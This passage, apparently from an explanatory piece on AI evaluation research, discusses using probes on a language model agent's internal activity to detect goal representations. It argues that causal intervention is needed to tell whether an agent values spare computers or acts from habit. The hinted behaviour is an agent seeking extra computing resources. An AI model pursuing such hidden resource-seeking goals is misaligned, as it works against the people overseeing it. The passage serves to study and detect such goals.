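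Internal evidence could help when the behavioral results are mixed. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also uses probes to try to read information about goals from a model's internal activity before and after it reasons. Finding a representation of spare computers would not alone show that the agent values them, because an agent acting from habit might represent them too. Experimenters would also need to alter that representation and see whether the agent's choice of route changed.
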